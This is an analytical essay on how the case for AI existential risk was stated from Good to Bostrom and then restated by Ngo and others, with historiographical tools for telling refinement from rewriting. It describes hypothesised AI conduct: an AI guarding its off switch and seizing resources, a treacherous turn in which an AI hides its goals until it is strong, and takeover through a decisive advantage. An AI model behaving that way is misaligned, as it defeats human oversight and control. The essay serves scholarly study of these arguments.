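# The AI risk case restated, 2020 to 2025: refinement, new canon or rewriting?

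## What was the AI risk case before 2020, and where was it written down?

The AI risk case is the argument that advanced artificial intelligence may pursue goals people did not intend and so permanently disempower or kill humanity. Its proponents developed it over about half a century in conference papers, book chapters, mailing-list messages and blog posts, without central coordination. Between 2020 and 2025, some of them restated it in single, ordered texts. Readers disagree about whether those texts refine the older argument, replace it, or change it while presenting the new version as what people had meant all along. Settling that disagreement requires knowing what the older argument was.

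### From Good to Omohundro

The case starts with a feedback loop. The British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker in Alan Turing's team, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. He thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

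His better-known paper of 1965 tightened the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. (For a simple picture, take a software team that spends a year writing a program slightly better than the team itself at writing such programs. The program writes its own successor in less than a year, the successor is quicker still, and the team soon has nothing to contribute.)

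Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, quotes the passage in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* but ends the quotation just before this condition, the only clause in the passage about control. According to Gizmodo, people who quote Good also tend to leave out the paper's hopeful opening sentence. Many later readers probably first read the passage in shortened form.

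In these passages Good gave no reason why a very capable machine would turn out harmful. The writer Vernor Vinge, drawing on Good, warned in 1993 of the possible extinction of the human race. But *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) treats all the work of that period as speculation with no formal framework.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a March 2008 conference talk, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help it in every future game. It has reason to guard its goal, because replacing chess with some other aim would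 be a disaster by its current standards. It also has reason to stop people from reaching its off switch, because it can't play chess once it is switched off. More computers and more energy would help it too, even if they currently belong to someone else. Omohundro concluded that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

An agent with almost any goal other than chess would also have reasons to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this pattern instrumental convergence.

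Omohundro also leaned on a result from economics to predict what self-improving machines would turn into. By the expected utility theorem, an agent must act as if it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $U$ scores each possible outcome $o$ and $P$ is the agent's own estimate of how likely that outcome is. If it does not, others can exploit it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and end up back where they started. Omohundro expected a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself to remove such flaws in advance, and so to end up close to the perfectly rational agent of the economics textbooks. He allowed for some exceptions. An agent might gain, for example, by rewriting its own goals to include costly revenge and then showing this to its rivals as a deterrent.

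Critics particularly disputed this step. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously maximise any utility function, and they leave open whether an advanced AI would. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends toward ethics, which would make highly capable machines less of a threat than Omohundro thought. The chess-robot argument withstands a fair amount of the first criticism, since it needs only a system that plans ahead toward some goal. It is a weaker reply to Waser, because Omohundro took the goal as given.

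### Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky had been writing on the subject for years by then, and he kept replacing his earlier work. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described how to design an AI with benevolent ("Friendly") goals. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) updated the part about what such an AI should aim for. In it, he joked that the text would hold up until late June, then added that it had gone out of date in two days. In 2006 he posted drafts of two book chapters. He called one of them the "new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to redirect links from the older text to it. He made these changes publicly, and readers could tell which text had replaced which.

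That chapter appeared as Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, in an Oxford volume that Bostrom co-edited. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the topic to cite. So he wrote mostly from his own perspective, and began by explaining why people predict AI badly. He argued that people guess what another mind will do by imagining themselves in its place, which works well enough between humans because human minds are nearly identical. He pictured a map of all possible minds with humanity as a tiny circle in one corner, and suggested that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

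Yudkowsky used a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to show how good intentions could go wrong. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learned as the basic emotion of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky replied that while such a machine is weak, it can produce smiling faces only by doing what people want. Once it is strong enough, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces if those satisfy the same classifier, and its makers would have seen nothing wrong during development. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of acting on them, with one particular kind of neural network.

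Yudkowsky's treatment of the intelligence explosion was more quantitative than Good's. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction and asked how many further improvements each improvement triggers on average. If the average is 0.9994, one initial improvement leads to about 1,670 in total, since $1/(1-0.9994) \approx 1{,}670$, and the process then dies out. If it is 1.0006, the process can keep growing without limit. Because the difference between these rates is so small, researchers adding to a system slowly and steadily could move from a modest gain to a runaway one without any jump in their own effort. Yudkowsky gave no measurement of the real figure for AI and said he would not offer narrow confidence intervals.

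He also explained in one line why such a machine could kill people without being hostile to them: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, made the same point in its short summary of the case. On this view, robots that rebel out of resentment are science fiction, and the danger is that an AI may have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive.

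### "Five theses, two lemmas"

By 2013 most parts of the AI risk argument had names, and Yudkowsky listed them in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a MIRI blog post of a few pages. The post is an early consolidating statement, meaning a single text that gathers a scattered argument and sets it out in order. Yudkowsky presented the theses as answers to purely factual questions about AI.

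The intelligence explosion thesis adds a timescale to Good's idea. A sufficiently smart AI could quickly make large gains in ability, such as by improving its own algorithms or buying or stealing server time, and use those gains to make more. Yudkowsky claimed that it would reach a very high level of intelligence before it ran out of quick ways to improve.

The orthogonality thesis, which takes its name from a 2012 paper by Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The stock example is a machine that is brilliant at planning and cares only about the number of paperclips in existence. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a machine can have plenty of that without ever coming to care about something else. The thesis is a claim about what is possible. If it is true, a smart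 enough machine won't automatically be a good one, but how likely any particular goal is remains open. Yudkowsky also drew a hopeful conclusion from the thesis, that a Friendly AI can exist.

Omohundro's drives reappear as the convergent instrumental goals thesis. Filling a galaxy with happy beings takes matter and energy, and so does filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky added a qualification that summaries often omit. By orthogonality, an agent can have a final preference against doing a particular thing, so an AI that loved people would not want to break them up for spare atoms. The threat comes from convergence combined with goals that give no weight to people.

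The complexity of value thesis was meant to explain why a machine's goals would be likely to leave people out. Yudkowsky stated it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and claimed that even an idealised version of human preferences would need a long program. "Make people happy" is a short instruction that omits nearly everything else people care about, and he expected a machine with that goal to turn everyone's pleasure centres up to maximum. A superintelligence with a randomly generated goal would be very unlikely to produce anything people find worthwhile. The arithmetic is easy to believe, since coin flips produce a given $n$-bit description about once in $2^n$ attempts. But developers do not choose goals at random, so it is harder to say how far the thesis applies to systems that people deliberately shape.

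The fragility of value thesis holds that values almost identical to ours can still lead to an outcome far from what humans want. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to somebody 90% similar to the person they wanted. His other example was an alien species that shared almost all human values but was much harder to bore. It might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience over and over with slightly different pixel colours.

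Yudkowsky said these theses "seem to imply" two lemmas. The first is that giving a self-improving machine a grab-bag of nice-sounding goals will end badly, and that its makers should aim for what Bostrom called indirect normativity, which means having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better. The second is that building a Friendly AI is possible but takes a large but bounded amount of extra work compared with building just any AI, partly because its goals must stay the same through perhaps a billion rounds of self-modification. The strategic implications were that people should start the basic research early and that a careful project would need some advantage over less careful competitors.

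The post contains no dates, no probability of extinction, and no step in which a machine hides its intentions. Yudkowsky ended it with a plan of work. He attached references to each thesis, citing Omohundro's paper, Bostrom's, an essay by the philosopher David Chalmers, and several of his own pieces. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, one reader of the forum LessWrong counted the post as part of the "standard MIRI literature".

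The standard version kept changing, though. In the same year, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) included another short summary of core theses about AI preferences. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) listed four premises as the most important ones behind the institute's mission. The first, that humans have a very general ability to solve problems across different domains, is not one of the five theses. In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote another numbered version, which the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2016). It starts with orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and it replaces the intelligence explosion with "rapid capability gain and large capability differences", a looser claim that covers AI getting far ahead of people by any route. These lists overlap a good deal, and someone who already agreed with MIRI would have found them interchangeable, but the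 differences would have mattered to a critic trying to work out which premises the conclusion depends on.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom, who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. He wrote in the preface that he was not arguing that a breakthrough in AI was close. Most of the book is about what would happen after one: how fast an intelligence explosion might go, what a superintelligence could do, and whether anyone could control it. The book set out the fullest version of the AI risk case to that point, including two concepts that later discussion relies on heavily.

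A decisive strategic advantage is a large enough lead over everyone else to take control of the world. Humans, for example, crossed some threshold slightly earlier than their close cousins, chimpanzees, and what happens to chimpanzees now depends on what humans decide. Yudkowsky had used this comparison in his 2008 chapter to illustrate what he called a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends on the goals of whichever mind crosses the threshold first. People later disputed how much Bostrom's argument relies on the lead opening up suddenly.

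The treacherous turn is the possibility that an AI behaves well while it is weak, because misbehaving would get it shut down or altered, and misbehaves once it is too strong for anyone to stop. Watching it while it is weak would therefore not reveal what it will do later. In the smiley-face story of 2008, the machine also passes its tests and fails later, but it deceives nobody and fails only because its circumstances and powers have changed. By 2016, Yudkowsky's own summary included deception. In the version on Econlib, a paperclip maximiser persuades its programmers that it is friendly and gives no sign otherwise until it is nearly certain of winning.

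The combined argument runs roughly as follows. An AI can be extremely capable and have almost any goal. Human values are hard to capture, so by default its goal will probably leave out most of what people care about. Most such goals give it reasons to gather resources and avoid interference. If it improves quickly, it may gain a decisive advantage before anyone else catches up. Its good behaviour until then is poor evidence that it is safe.

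Few of these parts were new in 2014. Burden and colleagues describe the book as the culmination of an era and as gathering ideas about superintelligence that were already in circulation. According to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Bostrom worked out Good's argument in detail and cited Yudkowsky on why people who picture AI as humanlike misjudge how abruptly it might seem to improve. Other parts had developed in blog posts such as Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", and in his long blog argument with the economist Robin Hanson over how fast AI would improve, which MIRI reissued as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). MIRI had decided to put little effort into expository writing in 2013, partly because Bostrom's book was forthcoming. Muehlhauser (2012), writing from inside the field, had already assembled a timeline of early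 ideas about AI risk.

*Superintelligence*, the obvious candidate for the "original" case, was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's tidied-up account of material that several people had produced over decades and for different purposes. Bostrom's terms then became the usual way to describe the earlier work, so it is now natural to write that Omohundro discovered instrumental convergence, a phrase he did not use. This is mostly harmless, but anyone who treats *Superintelligence* as the starting point is comparing newer texts with one that was already partly retrospective.

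The book became the standard reference. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* called it the most detailed argument for one particular kind of risk, but declined to endorse all of it. Popular accounts, such as the blogger Tim Urban's and *Superintelligence FAQ*, retold it for lay readers. But it did not bring the people working on the problem to a single view, and the reasoning varied even within MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's record of an October 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy, one speaker says that Yudkowsky's expectations were concentrated on certain developments while the speaker's own were more spread out, and that the two had come to favour technical research for somewhat different reasons.

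### Six arguments for one conclusion

Richard Ngo, then a newcomer to the field by his own description, ran into this variety at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI. He had assumed that the reasons people gave for worrying were facets of one idea. Afterwards he wrote "Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety", in which he counted at least six, distinct in the sense that a person could believe any one of them without believing the others:

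- Maximisers are dangerous. A superintelligent AI will act as if it maximises some utility function, nobody can write down one that matches human values, and it will improve too fast for anyone to correct it. Ngo called this the main thesis that Yudkowsky and Bostrom advanced when founding the field.
- The target loading problem. Even if people knew exactly what they wanted from an AI, they would not know how to make one that tries to do it. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, and humans ended up with many other goals.
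- The prosaic alignment problem, which Ngo took from the researcher Paul Christiano. AI built without any new insight into intelligence comes to run the economy, competition punishes anyone who slows down to be careful, and people gradually lose the ability to correct the systems they depend on.
- The human safety problem, which Ngo associated with Wei Dai. No human would reliably use absolute power well over very long periods, so an AI that faithfully carries out some person's values is not safe either.
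- Misuse and vulnerabilities. AI that does exactly what it is told could still help someone to build terrible weapons or a very stable dictatorship, or could cause a disaster through a bug.
- Large impacts. Advanced AI will change the world so much that steering it matters, whatever the details. In the strong version, humans become the second most intelligent species on the planet and should expect to lose control of their future.

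Only the first is recognisably the argument of "Five theses". The prosaic version does not require an intelligence explosion, and misuse does not even require misaligned AI (AI whose goals or behaviour conflict with what its makers intend).

Ngo was unsure what to make of the list. He thought that more arguments for a conclusion ought to make it more likely, but also that it is a warning sign of motivated reasoning when a field keeps its conclusion and changes its reasons. On the other hand, he noted that people in the 1930s could have worried about nuclear weapons for several unrelated reasons and been right to worry. Dai thought the warning was unfair to the field's founders, since many of the other arguments had come up in early discussions but people had never written them up as clearly as the one about maximisers. Because so much of the early material is in old threads, that defence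 is plausible but hard to check. Another essay, *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, dealt with the same changes.

He later wrote in a note at the top of the essay that he now saw the first three arguments and the strong version of the last as facets of one core argument, which he called the "second species" argument. He had originally presented these four positions as logically independent.

By the end of the 2010s, many authors had made the AI risk case, but there was no single statement of it that they all accepted. A critic who showed that AI would improve gradually would have answered the main scenario in Yudkowsky's chapter but not Christiano's argument. A defender could sincerely reply to almost any objection by pointing to another existing version of the case.

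Four later texts restated the case. Ngo wrote "AGI safety from first principles" (2020), and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021). Yudkowsky wrote "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022). He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Kraus (2025) reviewed for the legal and policy site Lawfare.

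## How can a later statement be compared with an older, scattered argument?

The older material is so varied that a reader can easily find a quotation to support calling any of these four texts a refinement, a new canon or a rewriting. The labels are useful only if evidence could show that they are wrong.

### Three definitions

A refinement makes an argument more precise or better supported while keeping its main premises and its conclusion. A newer text is not a refinement if it gives up or replaces even one essential premise of the older text, or if it reaches a substantially different conclusion. A premise is essential if the argument no longer supports its stated conclusion without it. Changes of tone, length and vocabulary don't affect whether a text is a refinement.

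A retrospective canon is a set of texts that people treat as the authoritative statement of an argument older than the texts themselves. Whether texts form such a canon depends on how readers treat them, so it can't be determined from their content alone. The texts are not a canon if the people who teach, defend and attack the argument still mostly use older texts, or no text in particular. An author can't make a text canonical just by declaring it so. Yudkowsky called a draft chapter the new standard introduction in 2006, but whether it became the standard depended on who used it.

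An argument has been implicitly rewritten if an essential premise or the conclusion has changed, but someone presents the new version, or readers take it, as what the argument had been all along. Clarifying an old idea doesn't count. A charge of implicit rewriting fails if the older text already contained the supposedly new premise, or if the author announces the change and readers understand it as one. Implicit rewriting doesn't require bad faith, since people misremember their own arguments.

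A text may fit none of these categories. For example, Yudkowsky openly replaced some of his early arguments with different ones, which is neither refinement nor implicit rewriting.

A text may also fit more than one of these categories. It can easily be both a refinement and canonical, because the first depends on its content and the second on how people use it. It can also sharpen one premise and replace another without saying so, in which case it refines part of the argument and rewrites the whole. Its status can change after publication too. In 1973 the philosopher Michael Dummett published a book that presented the logician Gottlob Frege as the founder of modern philosophy of language. The book gave little sense of how much Frege's main project, deriving arithmetic from logic, had mattered to him. Dummett wrote in the preface that a second volume would cover the mathematics, but it took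 another eighteen years. Although he had told readers what was missing, a one-sided view of Frege dominated in the meantime, as Beaney (2013) recounts in *Analytic Philosophy and History of Philosophy*.

### Misremembering and false coherence

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives the best-known account of how a field can lose track of its own changes. Kuhn, a historian of science, argued that because textbooks teach the problems and methods that scientists currently accept, scientists have to rewrite them after every revolution, meaning a change in a field's questions, concepts and standards. The new textbooks mention only the parts of older work that look like contributions to current problems, so students come to think that earlier scientists were working on today's questions and had partly answered them.

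Kuhn gives the example of Newton, who credited Galileo with discovering that a constant gravitational force makes a falling body cover a distance proportional to the square of the elapsed time. Galileo's theorem does take that form when restated in Newton's concepts, but Galileo rarely mentioned forces when he discussed falling bodies. Newton was crediting him with the answer to a question he had not asked. Kuhn also cites the chemist John Dalton, who left three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at his atomic theory. All three give the impression that he was interested from early on in the proportions in which substances combine, the problem he became famous for solving. According to Kuhn, the problem seems to have occurred to Dalton only along with its solution, when most of his creative work was done.

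Kuhn thought textbook writers had good practical reasons to leave history out, and the same goes for anyone who writes a consolidating statement. A newcomer who wants to know whether AI is dangerous doesn't need to know who changed their mind in 2011. On Kuhn's account, though, the later statement can't be used as evidence of what earlier authors believed. His account also gives a reason to check authors' recollections of their own views against what they wrote at the time, as one would with Dalton.

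Kuhn explained how a rewriting could go unnoticed, but that is not evidence that one occurred in a particular case. A history might look smooth because someone rewrote it or because people built on each other's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, it is also controversial whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has ever happened.

In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, the historian of political thought Quentin Skinner (1969) described scholars arguing over whether the medieval writer Marsilius of Padua had a doctrine of the separation of powers, because he had distinguished a ruler's executive role from the people's legislative one. The doctrine grew out of a historical thesis that only appeared about two centuries after Marsilius died, and he was not writing about political freedom. Skinner thought both sides were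 confused. Since "failing presupposes trying", as he put it, even the scholars who answered "no" were assuming that Marsilius could have meant to take part in the debate.

Skinner also objected to treating everything an author wrote as one body of thought. John Locke defended a strongly authoritarian position in his earliest political writings. Scholars still call his politics "liberal", which fits the views he held in his fifties but would have rejected in his thirties. When a writer seems to contradict himself, interpreters often look for a hidden unity, though the simplest explanation is that he did. Tan (2023), in *Texts and Traditions in Chinese and Comparative Philosophy*, considers how such mistakes might arise in work on ancient Chinese texts, so the problem is probably not limited to European political thought.

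Skinner held that nobody can be said to have meant something they could never have been brought to accept as a correct description of what they meant. A 2008 author on AI risk therefore cannot be credited with a position in a dispute that began in 2022. The rule still allows a good deal of interpretation, as long as the result is something the author could have intended to tell readers at the time.

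Most of the authors discussed here are alive and can be asked what they meant. Their answers are some evidence, but they come years later, from people whose views may have changed. Locke at fifty-five, for example, would have been a poor witness to what he believed at thirty.

Skinner went further and denied that philosophy has perennial problems, saying there are only individual answers to individual questions. If that were always true, comparing an older argument with a newer one would be nearly hopeless. The problem is much smaller here than it would be for Plato and Hobbes, because the writers on AI risk worked within a few decades of each other, read each other's work and often replied to it by name. Skinner also granted that some writers, perhaps Hobbes, did have a coherent system, so readers don't always impose the coherence they find.

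### Reconstructing an argument on purpose

A statement that consolidates scattered writings is very often a rational reconstruction, which Beaney defines as a redescription and reorganisation of a body of ideas that shows how its elements are logically related. Bertrand Russell's 1900 book on Leibniz is a close parallel. Leibniz never set out his philosophy as a systematic whole, so Russell identified five principal premises in his writings and tried to rebuild the system that, in his words, "Leibniz should have written". He then pointed out where the premises conflicted.

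The philosopher Ernst Cassirer admired Russell's book on Leibniz but objected that its search for contradictions gave all of Leibniz's statements equal weight. Leibniz might have made two conflicting statements at different stages of his life, or in reply to different people. This objection bears directly on the AI risk case. A contradiction in a reconstruction may really be a change of mind, and premises that fit together may form a tidy argument that nobody held at any one time.

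Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, defended a more aggressive kind of reconstruction. In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, Lakatos (1970) separated "internal" history, which a given theory of scientific method can explain as rational progress, from "external" history, which covers the remaining psychological and social factors. He allowed that internal history might sometimes be a "radically improved version" of the facts, and suggested telling it in the main text and using footnotes to show how actual history had "misbehaved". Kuhn replied that this was "not history at all but philosophy fabricating examples".

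Lakatos later called the footnote remark an unsuccessful joke and said he had never written history that way. Schindler (2024), in *Beyond footnotes*, found at least one case where he had. The chemist William Prout had proposed that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Lakatos described Prout as knowing that chlorine's measured weight was 35.5 and holding out for 36 anyway. Prout actually believed it was 36, as Lakatos said in a footnote. Schindler regards the distortion as minor, and it may have been for Lakatos's purposes. It would be serious in a restatement, because it credits Prout with keeping his theory in the face of evidence he didn't know about.

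A more defensible version of the idea treats reconstruction as only a first step, which Nanay (2010), in *Rational Reconstruction Reconsidered*, points out was Lakatos's view. The historian should then compare the result with actual history, and criticise the reconstruction where it is unhistorical as well as the history where it was irrational. Schindler adds that reconstructing an argument's logic doesn't require anyone to distort the facts. He also takes from Lakatos a test for choosing between rival theories of scientific method, which favours the theory on which more of the historical record counts as rational. For the AI risk case, a similar test would favour the reconstruction that accounts for more of what the older authors wrote, without dismissing awkward passages as slips.

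The philosopher Richard Rorty was the most permissive of the four. In *The historiography of philosophy*, Rorty (1984) held that we should do both historical reconstruction, which follows Skinner's rule and describes dead thinkers in their own terms, and rational reconstruction, which restates them in ours. Rorty thought the anachronism of rational reconstruction was unobjectionable if people do it "in full knowledge of their anachronism". In the same way, we say that Columbus discovered America, though he thought he had reached Asia. Rorty even thought it reasonable to imagine that Locke learned what he had really meant only after talking with Jefferson, Marx and Rawls in heaven.

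Rorty's idea of rational reconstruction is the best available defence of somebody who writes "what the argument was really getting at". In his sense the phrase could be fair, but readers will usually take it in Skinner's sense, as a report of what people meant at the time. Rorty expected historical reconstructions to converge, since a newly found manuscript could confirm one of them. He saw no reason for rational reconstructions to converge, because philosophers of different schools would each re-educate Plato differently before arguing with him. So two good restatements of the AI risk case could differ on its essential premises without that making either one wrong about the past. But it would be a mistake to present either as the only thing the older authors could have meant.

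Rorty's remaining two genres concern canons. *Geistesgeschichte* tells a large-scale story about how people came to ask the questions they now think important. Its author chooses the characters, and their writings become a reading list. Rorty admitted that the purpose is self-justification and that "victors get to choose their ancestors", but he thought communities needed such stories. He wanted to abolish the other genre, doxography, which takes a fixed list of authors and makes each of them answer a fixed list of questions, whether or not they had asked them. An example would be a chart recording I. J. Good's "position" on the orthogonality thesis.

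Beaney notes that Rorty first recommended doing historical and rational reconstruction separately, but later wrote that they can never be that independent, because one has to go back and forth between them many times. The later view seems right. Nobody can look for the premises of an old argument without some idea of what the argument is, and reading the old passages may then show that this idea was wrong.

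### A six-step procedure

These tools suggest a procedure, which may need more than one pass.

1. Choose the baseline, meaning the older text or reading against which to compare the newer statement. It may be the same author's earlier text, the most cited earlier text, or what readers took the case to be.

2. Match dated passages, not slogans. The same words can express different premises: Kuhn observed that Robert Boyle's definition of a chemical element is close to the modern one, yet Boyle offered it in order to argue that no such thing exists. Versions matter as well. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that Skinner had revised nearly every essay for his collection *Visions of Politics*, so that readers who want the originals must go back to them. The reviewer found it ironic that a critic of imposed coherence should impose it on himself.

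3. Mark each premise as kept, narrowed, added, dropped or made optional. A narrowed premise covers fewer cases than before. An optional premise still appears, but the conclusion no longer needs it. If the older author never addressed a point, that is different from denying it, and the marking should keep the two apart.

4. Compare the strength of the conclusions. An author can keep every premise and still move from "could" to "will", from disempowerment to extinction, or from a conditional claim to an unconditional one.

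5. Ask whether the author disclosed the change. The philosopher Saul Kripke set a good example when he wrote that he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck me". Philosophers took the hint and named the resulting thinker "Kripkenstein". Ngo's note at the top of his own essay, explaining that he no longer saw all of its arguments as separate, is a more modest case.

6. Ask whether new evidence prompted the change. The evidence has to predate the change, and ideally the author cites it. It is also worth asking whether the opposite evidence would have moved the argument the other way.

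The marks on the premises and the strength of the conclusion determine whether a text is a refinement. Whether the changes were disclosed then distinguishes open revision from rewriting, though readers may miss a disclosure. Whether new evidence prompted a change affects how reasonable the change was, but not which label fits. None of these steps can establish that a text is canonical, which requires evidence about what people cite, assign and argue against.

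### An invented example

Suppose an author argues, in a widely read essay, that AI might improve in a sudden jump and that the first system across the gap would then take control. She puts the chance of a jump at 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe given a jump at 0.8. She discusses no other route to catastrophe, so her argument supports a risk of

$$0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40.$$

Ten years later a second author restates the case. He keeps both numbers and adds that catastrophe could also follow from gradual progress, with a chance of 0.3 if there is no jump. His total is

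$$0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55.$$

| Premise | Older essay | Newer text | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden jump is likely enough to matter | 0.5, essential | 0.5, one of two routes | made optional |
| A jump would probably be catastrophic | 0.8 | 0.8 | kept |
| Gradual progress could be catastrophic | not addressed | 0.3 | added |

The second author's argument no longer requires a jump, which was an essential premise of the first. Dropping this premise widens the claim, because the danger no longer depends on a jump, although people tend to expect an argument to get weaker when it loses a premise.

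The difference is clearest if the chance of a jump changes. Call it $j$. The older argument gives a risk of $0.8j$, and the newer one gives

$$0.8j + 0.3(1-j) = 0.3 + 0.5j.$$

If later evidence lowers $j$ from 0.5 to 0.1, the older figure falls from 0.40 to 0.08, and the newer one only from 0.55 to 0.35. A critic who spent the decade arguing against jumps has almost defeated the first argument but weakened the second much less, because the gradual route accounts for 0.27 of the remaining 0.35.

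Most of the total now depends on the 0.3, which needs separate support from the 0.8. If the first author thought a jump was dangerous because nobody would have time to react, gradual progress removes that reason, and the second author has to supply another, such as competition that prevents companies from slowing down. Without one, a sceptic could replace the 0.3 with 0.05. With $j$ at 0.1, the total would be $0.08 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.125$.

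The new text drops the older essay's assumption of a jump, so it is more than a refinement. If the second author acknowledges that earlier versions made this assumption, he has openly revised the argument, and the revision may be a very good one, but if he writes that the argument never needed a jump, he has rewritten it.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose that three years before her essay, the first author had warned a small mailing list that gradual progress could be just as dangerous because competitors would not slow down. Compared with that warning, the second author's text looks like a refinement, because he has restored a premise and put a number on it. Compared with the essay, he has made an essential premise optional.

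Most readers may have remembered the essay as a story about a machine that takes over in a weekend, in which case the new text would seem to them a different argument. Or they may have taken away the vaguer idea that machines smarter than people are dangerous however they arrive, and would think the new text repeated what they had already read. Establishing which is true requires reviews, summaries and published objections from the period. Recollections gathered afterwards are less useful, for the reason Dalton illustrates.

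The relevant baseline usually depends on the claim being checked. "I have always thought this" is a claim about the author's own earlier writing. "The case never depended on a jump" is a claim about the public argument, so the text to check is the one that people cited and argued over. Showing that critics attacked a caricature requires both the cited text and evidence of how readers interpreted it.

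It is easy to choose a poor baseline for the AI risk case. A text that starts from competition between companies would look like a replacement for Yudkowsky's "Five theses" but a refinement of Christiano's argument. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the natural choice if the baseline should be the most cited text, but it was already a reconstruction of other people's work. The disputes are over whether the difficulty was ever specifying human values, whether the case ever depended on a sudden jump, and why the conclusion survived a change of technology. Each involves a different claim about the past, so they may need different baselines.

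It helps to choose which older texts will serve as the baseline before comparing, and to report where other baselines would give a different result. Otherwise a defender can search the archives for the earliest message that contains the new premise, while a critic can pick the crudest popular summary. A forgotten message shows what its author once thought, but not that critics who answered the famous essay were answering the wrong argument.

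## What did the reports by Ngo and Carlsmith keep, drop and add?

Richard Ngo and Joseph Carlsmith were both reconstructing a case for AI risk that other people's writing had defined by the mid-2010s, and both wanted to know how much of it to believe. Ngo had just left full-time technical safety work for a PhD so that he could study the arguments. Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

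The best baseline for the two reports is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the standard reference when they appeared. Using Yudkowsky's "Five theses" instead would give much the same result, but using Christiano's argument would change it in places.

### Ngo's "second species" argument

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo said he was dissatisfied with the existing arguments because he found the early work less relevant to modern machine learning and the recent work scattered and brief. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person.) At first he meant only to summarise what others had said, but he wrote that as the text grew to about 15,000 words, it increasingly represented his own views rather than anyone else's.

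A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where Ngo posted the report, asked why the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, the treacherous turn or Goodhart's law should be any less relevant to modern machine learning, and suggested Facebook's feed algorithm as a test case. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises for it.) The question was reasonable, because none of these ideas is specific to one technology. Ngo's report keeps most of them, but he no longer uses them to predict how an AI will behave before asking what goals, if any, its training would give it.

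His core argument is short. People control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually be better than people at the tasks by which people keep that control. If those AIs don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to shape a worthwhile future. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Ngo defended a version with four premises, claiming that without a concerted effort to prevent it there is a significant chance that:

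1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will be misaligned, so the AIs will aim at outcomes people don't want.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo gave no probabilities, but in the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* he ranked the premises by how confident he was in each, assuming the ones before it. A reader wrote the ranking out in symbols:

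$$P(1) \ge P(4 \mid 1,2,3) \ge P(3 \mid 1,2) \ge P(2 \mid 1).$$

So Ngo was surest that people will build superintelligent AI. He was least sure that it will be an agent with large-scale goals.

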